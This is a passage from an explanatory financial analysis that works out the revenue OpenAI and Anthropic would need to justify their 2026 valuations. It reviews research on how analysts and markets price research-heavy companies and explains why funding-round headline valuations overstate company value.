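In the reference case, OpenAI needs year-ten revenue of $1.321 trillion and Anthropic $1.469 trillion, which would give them free cash flow of about $330 billion and $367 billion. In the favourable case, with a discount rate of 10% and a mature cash margin of 40%, the required revenue falls to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic. The lower discount rate accounts for more of the difference than the higher margin.

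| Discount rate | Cash margin in year ten | OpenAI's revenue, $ billion | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| 15% | 40% | 797 | 879 |
| 10% | 25% | 571 | 638 |
| 10% | 40% | 347 | 386 |

Analysts who value Anthropic directly tend to use rates nearer the bottom of the table. Damodaran used 9.74% and Rolfes 12%.

The 40% margin is harder to defend. Peterson compares it with ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, and Accenture, a consultancy. In their 2025 financial years, ServiceNow turned 34.5% of its revenue into cash after buying equipment, and Accenture 15.6%. Subtracting pay in shares lowers those figures to 19.7% and 12.6%, so even 25% is a good result for a company that pays its staff heavily in shares. Anthropic also has to pay cloud marketplaces, which handled 47% of its 2025 revenue and kept about 16% of those sales.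 At a mature margin of 15%, close to Accenture's, the two companies together would need $4.85 trillion at the 15% discount rate, up from $2.79 trillion in the reference case.

The reference case requires revenue to grow by 49% a year at OpenAI and 41% at Anthropic. Both have recently grown faster than that and are ahead of their required revenue paths. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its path required a little over $30 billion by then. However, annualised revenue had not grown in two months, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections.

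The later years are much harder. Between years nine and ten, Anthropic would have to add about $430 billion in revenue, more than six times its run rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### Cash after year ten

The next table follows Anthropic along the reference path.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 66 | 186 | 523 | 1,469 |
| Cash margin | −6.5% | 4% | 14.5% | 25% |
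| Free cash flow | −4 | 7 | 76 | 367 |
| Value today | −4 | 4 | 29 | 91 |

All ten years together are worth about $253 billion today. The terminal value supplies the other $712 billion, and the calculation takes five steps, in billions of dollars:

1. Cash in year ten: 1,469 × 25% = 367
2. Cash in year eleven: 367 × 1.02 = 375
3. Value in year ten of all later cash: 375 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) = about 2,880
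4. Value today: 2,880 ÷ 1.15^10 = 712
5. Share of the price: 712 ÷ 965 = 74%

The share is 75% for OpenAI and, by the same steps, 79% for Anthropic in the favourable case. Anthropic therefore needs less revenue in that case but depends more on cash in the distant future.

If Peterson counts only half of the terminal value, the requirement rises by more than 60%. Halving it could represent a company that loses its position to competitors after year ten. Slower progress towards profit has a smaller effect on the requirement.

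| Change to the reference case | OpenAI's revenue, $ billion | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | 1,440 | 1,634 |
| Half the terminal value | 2,168 | 2,389 |
| Operations need to justify only three quarters of the price | 982 | 1,090 |

OpenAI's early losses could be much larger than in any of these rows. On the reference path, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over the first five years, but the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to consume $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. When Peterson spread a deficit of that size over the first five years, OpenAI's requirement rose to $1.632 trillion in the reference case and from $347 billion to $443 billion in the favourable one.

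But the reference case may be too strict about the years after year ten. In it, Anthropic's growth drops from 41% to 2% in a single year, while investors still demand a 15% return from what would then be one of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic would then be worth about 2 times its revenue, compared with recent multiples of 8.4 for Alphabet and 6.7 for Meta. With a discount rate of 15% for ten years and 10% after that, Anthropic would need revenue of about $1.0 trillion, a third less than in the reference case.

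### The requirement at December 2026 prices

Anthropic's market value had reached nearly $2.2 trillion by 3 December 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Part of that value is cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the company raised about $119.5 billion from its flotation and a private placement. It already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Subtracting both amounts leaves roughly $2 trillion that its operations would have to justify.

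Peterson tested the same $2 trillion figure because some investors had expected Anthropic to go public at that value. To justify it, Anthropic would need year-ten revenue of $3.119 trillion in the reference case or $820 billion in the favourable case. The required revenue rises almost in proportion to the company's value. Each extra $100 billion of value adds about $160 billion in the reference case and about $42 billion in the favourable case.

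Anthropic's revenue has also grown since May, but doubling the starting revenue lowers the reference requirement by only 2% to 3%, because the terminal value depends only on year-ten revenue and most of the remaining value comes from years eight to ten. From the third-quarter run rate of $68 billion, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 46% a year for ten years in the reference case, or 28% in the favourable one.

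When Peterson wrote, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.43 trillion, which would require it to earn $2.253 trillion in the reference case or $593 billion in the favourable one. It has since cut its target to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, and with annualised revenue of $50 billion, the equation gives about $1.9 trillion in the reference case and $500 billion in the favourable one.

### A share of all AI spending

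Subscriptions alone could not bring in this much revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats, about four times and eleven times the numbers it reported in February 2026. At list prices, with most consumers on the cheapest plan, these subscriptions would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Customers who pay by use would have to spend another $295 billion in the favourable case, or $1.269 trillion in the reference case.

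Revenue can grow much more slowly than usage. On Vercel, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices grew by only about 15%. One month on one platform is weak evidence about the next ten years, but tokens are clearly a poor substitute for revenue in a forecast.

To test whether there would be enough customers' money, Peterson compares the requirement with everything that people and businesses might spend on AI software and services in 2036, including work that AI completes for them. He counts each payment once, when the final customer makes it:

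revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic = *S* × *c* × *s*

Here *S* is total spending, *c* is the share of it that reaches model makers, and *s* is the share of model makers' receipts that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The next table gives the share of total spending the two companies would need (*c* × *s*) at valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion.

| Total spending in 2036 | Reference case | Favourable case |
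|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

If total spending is $5 trillion and half of it goes to model makers, with the rest going to cloud companies, consultancies and application makers, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 112% of all model makers' revenue in the reference case, which is impossible. In the favourable case they would need 29%, leaving 71% for Google and others.

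The three totals are Peterson's assumptions. For comparison, he cites the research firm Gartner's forecast of $1.038 trillion in spending on AI software and services in 2026, though Gartner's categories differ from his and may count some payments twice. From there, spending would have to grow by 17% a year to reach $5 trillion by 2036, and by 25% a year to reach $10 trillion.

If Anthropic's operations are valued at $2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the two companies together would need about $5.0 trillion in revenue in the reference case and $1.3 trillion in the favourable one. The first figure is all of a $5 trillion market, and the second is about 26% of it. At December prices, an investor who wants a 15% return and expects a 25% margin therefore has to believe the market will be much larger than $5 trillion.

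The terms of the test also affect one another. OpenAI and Anthropic could raise *c* by doing more of the finished work themselves, but they would have to pay for extra staff, which would probably lower their cash margin. They could also raise prices, but some customers would then use less AI or stop using it, and total spending might shrink.

### Income beyond model access

Peterson also searched public documents for income that could fill the gap. Only advertising has a known and sizeable revenue. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), this rate reached $1 billion by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the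 rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

That is fast growth, but $3 billion a year is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue and roughly $3 per weekly user. For advertising to supply a tenth of the $1.321 trillion, OpenAI would have to earn $132 a year from each of a billion users, or $35 in the favourable case.

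Services are a second possibility. OpenAI controls the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it set up in May 2026 to install AI systems and redesign customers' work around them. Axios put the company's value at $14 billion, about 1% of OpenAI's own. OpenAI reportedly promised the outside investors a return of at least 17.5%, so if profits are modest, those investors could take much of them. Anthropic reportedly committed about $300 million for a minority stake in a similar venture with three investment firms.

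Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, is a guide to how large such businesses might become. Its free cash flow in 2025 was $10.9 billion. OpenAI would need about 30 times that amount to reach the $330 billion of the reference case, and Anthropic would need about 34 times to reach its $367 billion.

Royalties could have much higher margins, because another company would make and sell the product. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing deals and payment by results for scientific work. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in an automated laboratory, and the partners cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a share. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million, but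 Peterson found no drug candidate or royalty connected with it.

A very successful drug might have sales of $10 billion a year. With a 10% royalty, an AI company would receive $1 billion a year, so it would need 33 such drugs to supply a tenth of the cash flow OpenAI needs in the reference case. Drugs also take years to test, so most of this income would come late in the forecast or after it.

Finally, the companies can own parts of businesses that use AI. OpenAI has a stake of undisclosed size in Thrive Holdings, whose subsidiaries provide accounting and IT services, and it invested $500 million in SB Energy, which develops data centres. An analyst should add the value of such stakes to that of the company's own operations. If OpenAI owned 20% of a business with revenue of 100 and profit of 10, its share of the profit would be 2, and none of the business's revenue would count towards OpenAI's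 required revenue.

Customers can keep these gains for themselves. In 2025, the robot maker Figure replaced OpenAI's models with its own because it needed AI built for its machines. A company that depends on AI for its main product has good reason to do the same if its supplier asks for a large share of the profit.

### One price, many possible beliefs

Because Peterson's equation has several unknowns, investors who expect huge revenue and demand a high return can pay the same price as investors who expect a quarter of that revenue and accept a lower return. Peterson solved the equation for 648 combinations of assumptions, and we cannot tell from the price which of them, if any, buyers had in mind. Some buyers may not have estimated 2036 revenue at all.

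Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 in the last full week of November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and reached about $122 on 3 December. The company's value rose from roughly $1.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Under the reference assumptions, the revenue it needs in year ten rose by about $1.4 trillion in less than two weeks. Investors are unlikely to have changed their forecasts by that much. A fall in the discount rate from 15% to just under 12% would explain the whole increase in value with no change in expected revenue, but nobody can observe the rate investors used.

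The method is more useful for ruling out combinations of beliefs. For example, someone who expects AI companies to have consultancies' margins cannot also expect a 15% return from buying both companies at December prices, unless they expect the companies' combined revenue to eventually be well over $5 trillion a year. Peterson treats his results as conditional and does not claim that the companies are overpriced.

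### Rare, very large outcomes

Peterson's equation assumes one smooth path, but investors face many possible futures, including failure. A high discount rate roughly allows for failure. Discounting at 15% gives the same value as discounting at 10% and assuming a chance of about 4.3% each year that the company becomes worthless. On that reading, Anthropic has a 64% chance of surviving to year ten, and $1.469 trillion is the revenue it needs if it survives. Its average revenue across all outcomes, including failure, would be about $940 billion.

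A high discount rate does not allow for the opposite possibility, that growth far exceeds the path. Peterson mentions that this could happen, for example, if AI systems increasingly build their own successors, which would expand the market and make models cheaper to develop. Suppose investors believe Anthropic's operations have three possible values. The revenue figures below use the favourable case's rate and margin.

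| Chance | Value today | Revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.5 trillion | $0.19 trillion |
| 30% | $2 trillion | $0.82 trillion |
| 10% | $11 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Average | $2 trillion | $0.83 trillion |

The average revenue is almost the same as the $820 billion from the single path, so a reverse valuation gives a good estimate of the revenue investors need on average, but not of what they think will probably happen. In the most likely outcome here, Anthropic's revenue does not triple from its present level, and anyone who bought at a $2 trillion valuation loses three quarters of their money. More than half of the value comes from an outcome with a one-in-ten chance.

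The spending test also works less well for such a bet. Revenue of $4.7 trillion would be 94% of a $5 trillion market, but if Anthropic earned that much, AI would probably be doing a large part of all paid work, and total spending would be far above $5 trillion. So if investors are paying for the rare outcome, comparing average revenue with a fixed market makes the price look less plausible than it is.

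An optimist can defend almost any price this way by choosing a large enough outcome, so the probability needs as much scrutiny as a growth rate. If the chance of the $11 trillion outcome were 5% instead of 10%, and the probabilities of the other two outcomes kept their two-to-one ratio, the operations would be worth $1.5 trillion. There is no track record that would let anyone tell a 5% chance from a 10% one.

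## Do analysts and stock markets misjudge companies rich in intangibles?

Frontier AI companies are too young for anyone to know how well investors price them. Listed companies that spend heavily on research have a much longer record, which economists have used to test how well analysts forecast earnings and investors price shares.

Researchers have tested three separate claims about companies rich in intangibles: that analysts' forecasts for them are less accurate, that the forecasts are biased in one direction, and that the share prices are wrong. Suppose ten such companies each earn 100. If analysts forecast 60 for five of them and 140 for the other five, the forecasts are inaccurate but unbiased. If analysts forecast 120 for all ten, the forecasts are biased because they are all too optimistic. The share prices may still be right, because investors who know about this bias can lower every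 forecast to 100 before they buy.

### Larger errors and more disagreement

Barron, Byard and colleagues (2002), in *High-Technology Intangibles and Analysts' Forecasts*, measured analysts' agreement by the correlation between their forecast errors. Agreement was lower for companies with more intangible assets, and analysts were more uncertain about companies that had built their own intangibles and expensed the cost. Agreement was also low for high-tech manufacturers, and these companies' research spending explained this.

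An analyst's error has a part that every analyst shares, for example because nobody foresaw a recession, and a part of the analyst's own. Call the average squared size of the shared part *C* and that of the individual part *D*. If the individual parts are independent, then for *N* analysts:

squared error of one analyst = *C* + *D*

squared error of the average forecast = *C* + *D* ÷ *N*

agreement = *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

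The next table uses invented numbers and ten analysts.

| | Few intangibles | Many intangibles |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part, *C* | 6 | 8 |
| Individual part, *D* | 4 | 12 |
| Agreement | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Squared error of one analyst | 10 | 20 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 6.4 | 9.2 |

The single analyst's squared error doubles, while that of the average forecast grows by less than half. Barron and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts, where investors gained more by using the average instead of one analyst's figure when a company had more intangibles. They attribute this to analysts doing more of their own research when the accounts are uninformative. Some of the disagreement is therefore useful, since each analyst has found out something different.

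Feng Gu and Weimin Wang tested the accuracy of analysts' forecasts in 2005. Errors were larger for companies with more intangibles than is normal in their industry, and for companies with varied or novel technologies. Errors were smaller for drug and medical-equipment companies, which regulations require to disclose information about products under development. An AI company has to disclose much less about a model before releasing it.

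Newer studies also find that analysts' earnings forecasts are less accurate for research-heavy companies. Mohammadi, Basir and Beyhaghi (2015), in *Research Intensity and Financial Analysts Earnings Forecast*, found this among 2,253 companies listed in the United States. Elkemali (2024), in *R&D Expenditures and Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found it in 19,834 yearly observations of 1,603 European companies from 2005 to 2020. The difference between the median forecast of next year's earnings per share and the result averaged 3.3% of those earnings. In Elkemali's regression, raising research spending from nothing to 10% of sales adds 2.9 percentage points to that error and 3.4 points to the spread between analysts' forecasts, which averaged 10.1%.

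The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The same regression predicts that a company's error would fall by about 9 points if its market value doubled, which is impossible with an average error of only 3.3%.

Accounting rules also explain part of the effect. Suppose two companies each earn 100 before research costs, and analysts overestimate both companies' earnings by 5. If the first does no research, the error is 5%. If the second spends 80 on research and expenses it, its earnings are 20 and the error is 25%, even though analysts may understand both businesses equally well.

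### Weaker evidence that forecasts lean one way

Elkemali also found that analysts were too optimistic about research-heavy companies. Forecasts in his sample were on average 1.9% too high, and the excess was 2.2 points larger for companies that spent 10% of sales on research than for those that spent nothing. He suggests that analysts may flatter managers in the hope of getting better information, or may see research as a sign of growth and overlook the projects that fail.

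*Does R&D Influence Revisions in Earnings' Forecasts*, an earlier study of listed UK companies from 1990 to 2003, did not find this bias. Analysts revised their forecasts by larger amounts when a company did more research, but the revisions did not tend to go up or down. British analysts were evidently less certain about these companies, but not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Analysts' forecasts of share prices are more clearly optimistic. *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks* (Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues, 2016) compared analysts' one-year price targets for US shares with actual prices from 2003 to 2012. The targets implied returns 8 percentage points too high on average. The overestimate was about 4 points larger for the shares with the highest prices relative to accounting value than for those with the lowest. Research-heavy companies are often in the highly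 priced group, because expensing research keeps it out of their accounting value.

Analysts' mistakes are also partly predictable. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, found that the text of more than 1.1 million analyst reports strongly predicted the errors in the forecasts. If analysts made full use of what they knew, their reports would not predict their errors. None of this shows that investors paid the wrong price, since they can read the same reports skeptically.

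### What research-heavy shares returned

If investors undervalue a company's research, its shares should later return more than comparable shares, as profits exceed their expectations. In 1996, Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis estimated each company's research capital from its past spending, much as Peters and Taylor later did, and found that companies with more research capital relative to their market value had higher returns afterwards. They left open whether investors had undervalued the research or the higher returns were compensation for extra risk.

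*The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures* (Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis, 2001) tracked portfolios of all US listed companies, formed every April from 1975 to 1995. In the three years after each portfolio was formed, companies that reported research spending returned 19.65% a year, and companies that did not returned 19.50%. Chan and colleagues suspect that the reputation of research-heavy shares came from a few large successes, such as Microsoft and Merck.

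Sorting companies by research spending relative to sales also made little difference to returns. Shares in the fifth of companies that spent the most by this measure returned 2.5% a year more than shares of similar size and price-to-book ratio, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Sorting companies by research spending relative to market value gave a very different result, shown in the table, where excess return is again measured against similar shares.

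| Fifth, by research ÷ market value | Average ratio | Yearly return, five years before | Yearly return, three years after | Yearly excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.7% | 29.2% | 15.1% | −1.7% |
| Second | 1.9% | 24.6% | 17.1% | −0.3% |
| Third | 3.6% | 21.0% | 19.1% | +1.1% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 16.9% | 21.0% | +2.2% |
| Highest | 16.6% | 9.9% | 26.2% | +6.1% |

The two rankings differ because the second one includes the share price:

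research ÷ market value = (research ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ market value)

A company can reach the highest fifth by spending heavily on research or by having a very low share price. Since the ratio of research to sales predicted little by itself, the price must matter a good deal. These companies had performed badly for five years, yet their managers kept paying for research when cutting it would have raised reported profits at once. Chan and colleagues think investors missed the confidence this showed. The companies' earnings then grew by about 17% a year, compared with 10% at companies without research.

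This suggests that investors undervalue research at companies that are out of favour, but not that they undervalue research in general. Differences in size and price-to-book ratio do not explain the excess return, which was still 5.4% a year when Chan and colleagues added an estimate of research capital to each company's book value before matching companies on those two measures.

Three later studies used other signs of valuable intangibles. Allan Eberhart, William Maxwell and Akhtar Siddique (2004) identified 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which a US company unexpectedly raised its research spending by a large amount. Over the next five years, these companies had higher profits and share returns than comparable ones. Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique concluded that investors had been slow to see the benefit, which again implies that the shares were undervalued.

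To study staff satisfaction, Alex Edmans (2011) followed a portfolio of the companies on a published list of the 100 best employers in America from 1984 to 2009. The portfolio returned 3.5% a year more than a standard model of risk predicted, and 2.1% a year more than other companies in the same industries. The companies also tended to beat analysts' profit forecasts. Investors could read the list but apparently gave it too little weight.

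Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy (2013) measured how good companies were at research by estimating how strongly each company's sales growth had followed its earlier research spending. Buying shares in heavy spenders with a good record and selling shares in heavy spenders with a poor one earned about 11% a year after adjustment for risk. Because this return is the gap between the two groups, it shows that investors failed to tell good researchers from bad ones, but not whether they undervalued the good, overvalued the bad, or did some of each.

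### High returns may be pay for risk

All these results depend on a judgement about what return would have been fair:

excess return = actual average return − fair return for the risk

Every test of whether shares are mispriced is also a test of the model of risk behind it. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders 110 on average in a year's time and then close. If investors want a return of 10%, they will pay 100 for it. If they think it is risky and want 15%, they will pay about 96 and earn 15% on average. An economist whose model treats 10% as fair would conclude from that return that the shares were undervalued, while one whose model treats 15% as fair would conclude that the price was right.

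Chan and colleagues found that the shares of research-heavy companies were more volatile. But volatility alone should not earn a higher return, because an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies can offset losses on failed projects with gains on successful ones. The extra return is fair compensation for risk only if research-heavy companies tend to do badly together, at times when investors can least afford the losses. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou explained the high returns of talent-dependent companies this way.

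Goyal and Wahal (2023), in *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns*, argue that the apparent undervaluation comes from a poor model. Using US data from 1975 to 2021, they first confirmed that the stocks of companies with high research spending had higher returns than two standard models predicted.

| Companies with high research spending relative to | Excess return, five-factor model | Excess return, q model |
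|---|---|---|
| Book value | 1.9% a year | 2.3% a year |
| Market value | 2.7% a year | 4.2% a year |

Both models predict higher returns for more profitable companies, but their measure of profit includes accounting entries such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Research-heavy companies look much more profitable when profit is measured in cash. When Goyal and Wahal used cash profits in the models, the predicted returns for these companies rose and the excess return was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also showed that research spending predicts higher cash profits for at least three years, so the shares behave like those of other companies with high future cash profits.

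About half of the companies in Goyal and Wahal's data reported no research spending, but accounting rules leave room to include it under general costs. Goyal and Wahal read old financial statements to find companies that were doing research without reporting it. Some of the companies counted as non-researchers in the 2001 study were probably doing research too, which weakens the older comparisons.

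The remaining puzzle is why shares in companies with high cash profits return so much. Bouchaud and colleagues, most of whom worked for the investment firm Capital Fund Management, looked for a risk that would explain these returns and did not find one. A strategy of buying such shares and selling those with low cash profits had few very bad months. Companies with the highest cash profits returned about 5 percentage points a year more than those with the lowest, but analysts' price targets implied slightly lower returns for them. Bouchaud and colleagues therefore think that investors overlook cash flow. If so, Goyal and Wahal have explained one error by another. Goyal and Wahal themselves acknowledge that a zero excess return does not rule out mispricing.

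Li's view that investors price intangible investment adequately is based on a small difference in returns. From 1993 to 2022, the fifth of companies with the most intangible investment beat Treasury bills by 1.05% a month, and the fifth with the least beat them by 0.88%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is not statistically significant, but returns vary so much that the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.9 to +1.2 points a month. The 6.1% a year that Chan and colleagues found is about half a point a month, well inside that range.

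Another of Li's results fits the conclusion badly. He calculated the monthly difference in return between companies with high and low intangible investment, and used it to explain the returns of other groups of shares in the same month. It explained a great deal after 1993, but this only shows that the shares of intangible-heavy companies rise and fall together, which they would do whether or not they were priced correctly. After Li allowed for five standard factors, the high-intangible companies still earned about 0.6% a month more than the low ones, or more than 7% a year. If this figure is as statistically certain as reported, buying the first group and short-selling the second would be more than twice as good, for its risk, as the cash-flow strategy of Bouchaud and colleagues. An error in the calculation seems more likely than an opportunity that good.

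Evidence other than share prices can help show whether a high return reflects investors' error or compensation for risk. The best employers in Edmans's study repeatedly earned more than analysts had forecast. Compensation for risk would not require profits to beat forecasts, so his result is harder to attribute to risk than a high return alone would be.

### Did the effects last?

Another test is whether the excess return persists after the study's sample period ends and after the study is published. If investors were mistakenly neglecting the shares, some will read the study and buy them, and the return should shrink. If the return was compensation for risk, it should continue. If it was a coincidence in the data, it should disappear as soon as the sample period ends, whether or not anyone reads the study.

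David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) applied this test to 97 published predictors of share returns. Returns from using them were 26% lower after the original samples ended and 58% lower after publication. So part of the typical effect was probably coincidence, part was probably an error that investors then corrected, and less than half remained. Most of the 97 predictors had nothing to do with intangibles.

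For research spending, the evidence is less direct. Goyal and Wahal found an excess of 2.7% to 4.2% for research relative to market value, lower than the 6.1% in the 2001 study. But they used different models and grouped companies differently. Their figure also combines the years before and after 2001, so it cannot show how much of the decline, if any, followed publication.

Hamid Boustanifar and Young Dae Kang (2022) extended Edmans's study of the best employers to 2020 and still found an excess return of 2% to 3% a year. Most of those years were already in Edmans's sample, so the average only partly reflects the later period. Any later reversal was too small to cancel the earlier gains.

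Allowing sensibly for these problems would cut the published excess returns roughly in half. The remaining undervaluation of neglected research companies would still be worth exploiting for an investor who could hold hundreds of them cheaply, but it would be too small to help much in valuing any one company.

### High growth forecasts tend to disappoint

In 1996, Rafael La Porta sorted US companies by analysts' forecasts of their long-term earnings growth. The companies with the highest forecasts later had lower stock returns than those with the lowest. La Porta concluded that investors had shared the analysts' excessive optimism.

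Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer revisited the question in 2019 with data from 1981 to 2015. The tenth of companies with the highest growth forecasts returned about 3% in the following year, and the tenth with the lowest forecasts returned about 15%. Around two thirds of those years came after La Porta's original data, so the pattern lasted long after its discovery. Risk doesn't easily explain the gap, because companies with the highest growth forecasts tend to swing more than others when the whole market moves, which should earn their owners a higher return.

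These companies had typically grown very fast for several years before analysts gave them such high forecasts. Their growth then slowed, and analysts spent the next few years lowering the forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating how common a group's distinguishing traits are. Future giants are more common among fast-growing companies than among others, so fast growth makes people think of giants and overestimate how many fast-growing companies will become one.

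In the model, people multiply the true chance of each outcome by a factor that compares the group with everyone else:

judged chance ∝ true chance × (chance in this group ÷ chance in other groups)^*θ*

The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 100%, and *θ* measures how strong the habit is. When *θ* is zero, people judge correctly. Bordalo and colleagues estimated it at close to 1.

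Suppose 8% of fast-growing companies become giants, compared with 2% of others. With *θ* at 1, the weight on becoming a giant is 0.08 × (0.08 ÷ 0.02) = 0.32, and the weight on not becoming one is 0.92 × (0.92 ÷ 0.98) = 0.86. When the two weights are scaled to add up to 100%, the judged chance of becoming a giant is 27%, more than three times the true 8%. Investors are right that a fast-growing company has better prospects than a slow one, but they pay far too much for it.

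The same four economists later found a similar pattern in the US market as a whole. When analysts became unusually optimistic about long-term earnings growth, shares tended to return less over the next few years.

This points towards overvaluation, while most of the research-spending studies point towards undervaluation. The results differ mainly because the studies select different companies. For example, suppose two companies each spend 10 a year on research. Investors have lost interest in the first and value it at 60, but they expect the second to dominate its industry and value it at 1,500. The first spends 17% of its market value on research, which puts it in the highest fifth of companies in the 2001 study. The second spends 0.7%, which puts it in the lowest fifth, and analysts probably also give it a very high growth forecast.

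The table from Chan and colleagues shows both patterns. Before the ranking, companies in the lowest fifth had returned 29% a year, and afterwards they did slightly worse than similar shares. Companies in the highest fifth had returned 10% a year, and afterwards they did much better than similar shares. In both cases, investors seem to have expected the recent past to continue for too long.

The studies suggest that investors often underrate research at companies they have given up on and overrate growth at companies they admire, but they don't support a general rule that markets misprice intangibles. The overrating can be smaller when a company spends heavily on research. Chan and colleagues found that highly priced companies usually had poor returns, but those that spent a lot on research relative to sales did about as well as the average share.

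### From hundreds of small companies to one very large one

Anthropic would not be in the group whose shares did best. Even if all its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 had been for research, a year of spending at that rate would be about 1.8% of a market value of $2.2 trillion. That is close to the average for the second-lowest fifth of companies by this ratio, which slightly underperformed similar shares. Counting every other operating cost except the donation charge as research would raise the ratio to only about 2.8%. Anthropic is also not a neglected company with five bad years behind it.

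The companies studied were also much smaller than Anthropic. A typical company in the highest fifth was worth about $44 million. Chan and colleagues gave every company equal weight, so small ones dominated the results, and the excess return reached 9.9% a year among the smallest. Few analysts follow such companies, and investors can easily overlook their research, whereas Anthropic already attracts wide attention.

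The growth-forecast studies are a closer match. Even Khan's base case assumes revenue growth of 47% a year for five years. Early revenue forecasts for Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly too low, but this does not put Anthropic outside the pattern, because La Porta's companies had also grown very fast before they began to disappoint. However, the pattern is an average over many companies and several decades, and the samples contain almost no company that grew so fast at such a size. It is a reason for caution about high growth forecasts, but it can't be used to calculate how far the price is too high.

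The studies of analysts apply partly to Anthropic. Elkemali found that analysts made smaller errors when forecasting larger companies, but large companies are usually old and stable, unlike Anthropic. The forecasts he studied were also for one year ahead. Most of Anthropic's value depends on cash flows after year ten, and no study has measured how accurately analysts forecast that far ahead.

Averaging several analysts' forecasts may help less for Anthropic than it did in the study by Barron and colleagues, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between analysts. Anthropic's analysts work from the same prospectus and face the same unknowns, above all how much better AI will become and how many rivals will keep up. If they are wrong about these, they will probably be wrong in the same direction, and adding more analysts will not reduce that error.

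The research-record method of Cohen, Diether and Malloy separates companies that are good at research from those that merely spend on it, so it would seem well suited to AI laboratories. But it is hard to apply to Anthropic because it needs many years of sales and research spending for each company. Anthropic has published accounts for only a short period, during which both figures rose steeply, so almost any relationship between them would fit the data.

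Share prices will not settle the matter soon either. Suppose Anthropic's shares really were undervalued and would earn 6% a year more than a fair return, and suppose the rest of their yearly return varied with a standard deviation of 50%. The number of years needed before the average stood two standard errors above zero would be:

(2 × 50 ÷ 6)² = about 280

Much of this variation cancels out across several hundred companies, so the studies could detect effects of a few per cent in two or three decades of data. OpenAI is not listed, so it has no daily share returns to test, only the prices that investors agree in funding rounds.

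## How far can funding-round and flotation prices be trusted?

Until November 2026, Anthropic's valuations came from funding rounds, as OpenAI's still do. In a round, a few investors pay the agreed price for a small part of the company, and the headline valuation applies that price to every other share. A flotation price has a similar weakness, because most of the shares stay off the market for months.

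### One price, several kinds of share

Founders and staff of a private company usually hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which typically give them the right to be repaid first if the company closes or is sold. Investors can also convert their preferred shares into common ones, which pays more than repayment if the company has done well.

headline valuation = price of the newest preferred share × number of all shares

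Suppose a company has 90 common shares and a new investor pays 100 for 10 preferred shares. The price is 10 a share, so the headline valuation is 1,000. Next year a buyer will pay either 1,000 or 200 for the whole company, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, the shares are worth:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| 10 preferred shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
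| 90 common shares | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| One common share | 10 | 1.11 | 5.56 |

The investor paid a fair price for the preferred shares, but the headline valuation is 67% above the company's value of 600. Without the shares' protection, the same investor would have paid only 60, and the headline valuation would have been correct.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 US unicorns, private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, and took each share class's rights from legal filings. They modelled what each company might be worth when its investors sell, and divided each outcome among the share classes as the filings require. They then solved for the company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. Headline valuations averaged 48% above that value, and 14 were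 more than double it. By this measure, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

Some investors had much stronger protection than the one in the example. About 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return in a flotation, and 30% had agreed to pay them before all other investors. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 and guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share in a flotation. It floated at $9 a year later and had to give them extra shares, at the other owners' expense.
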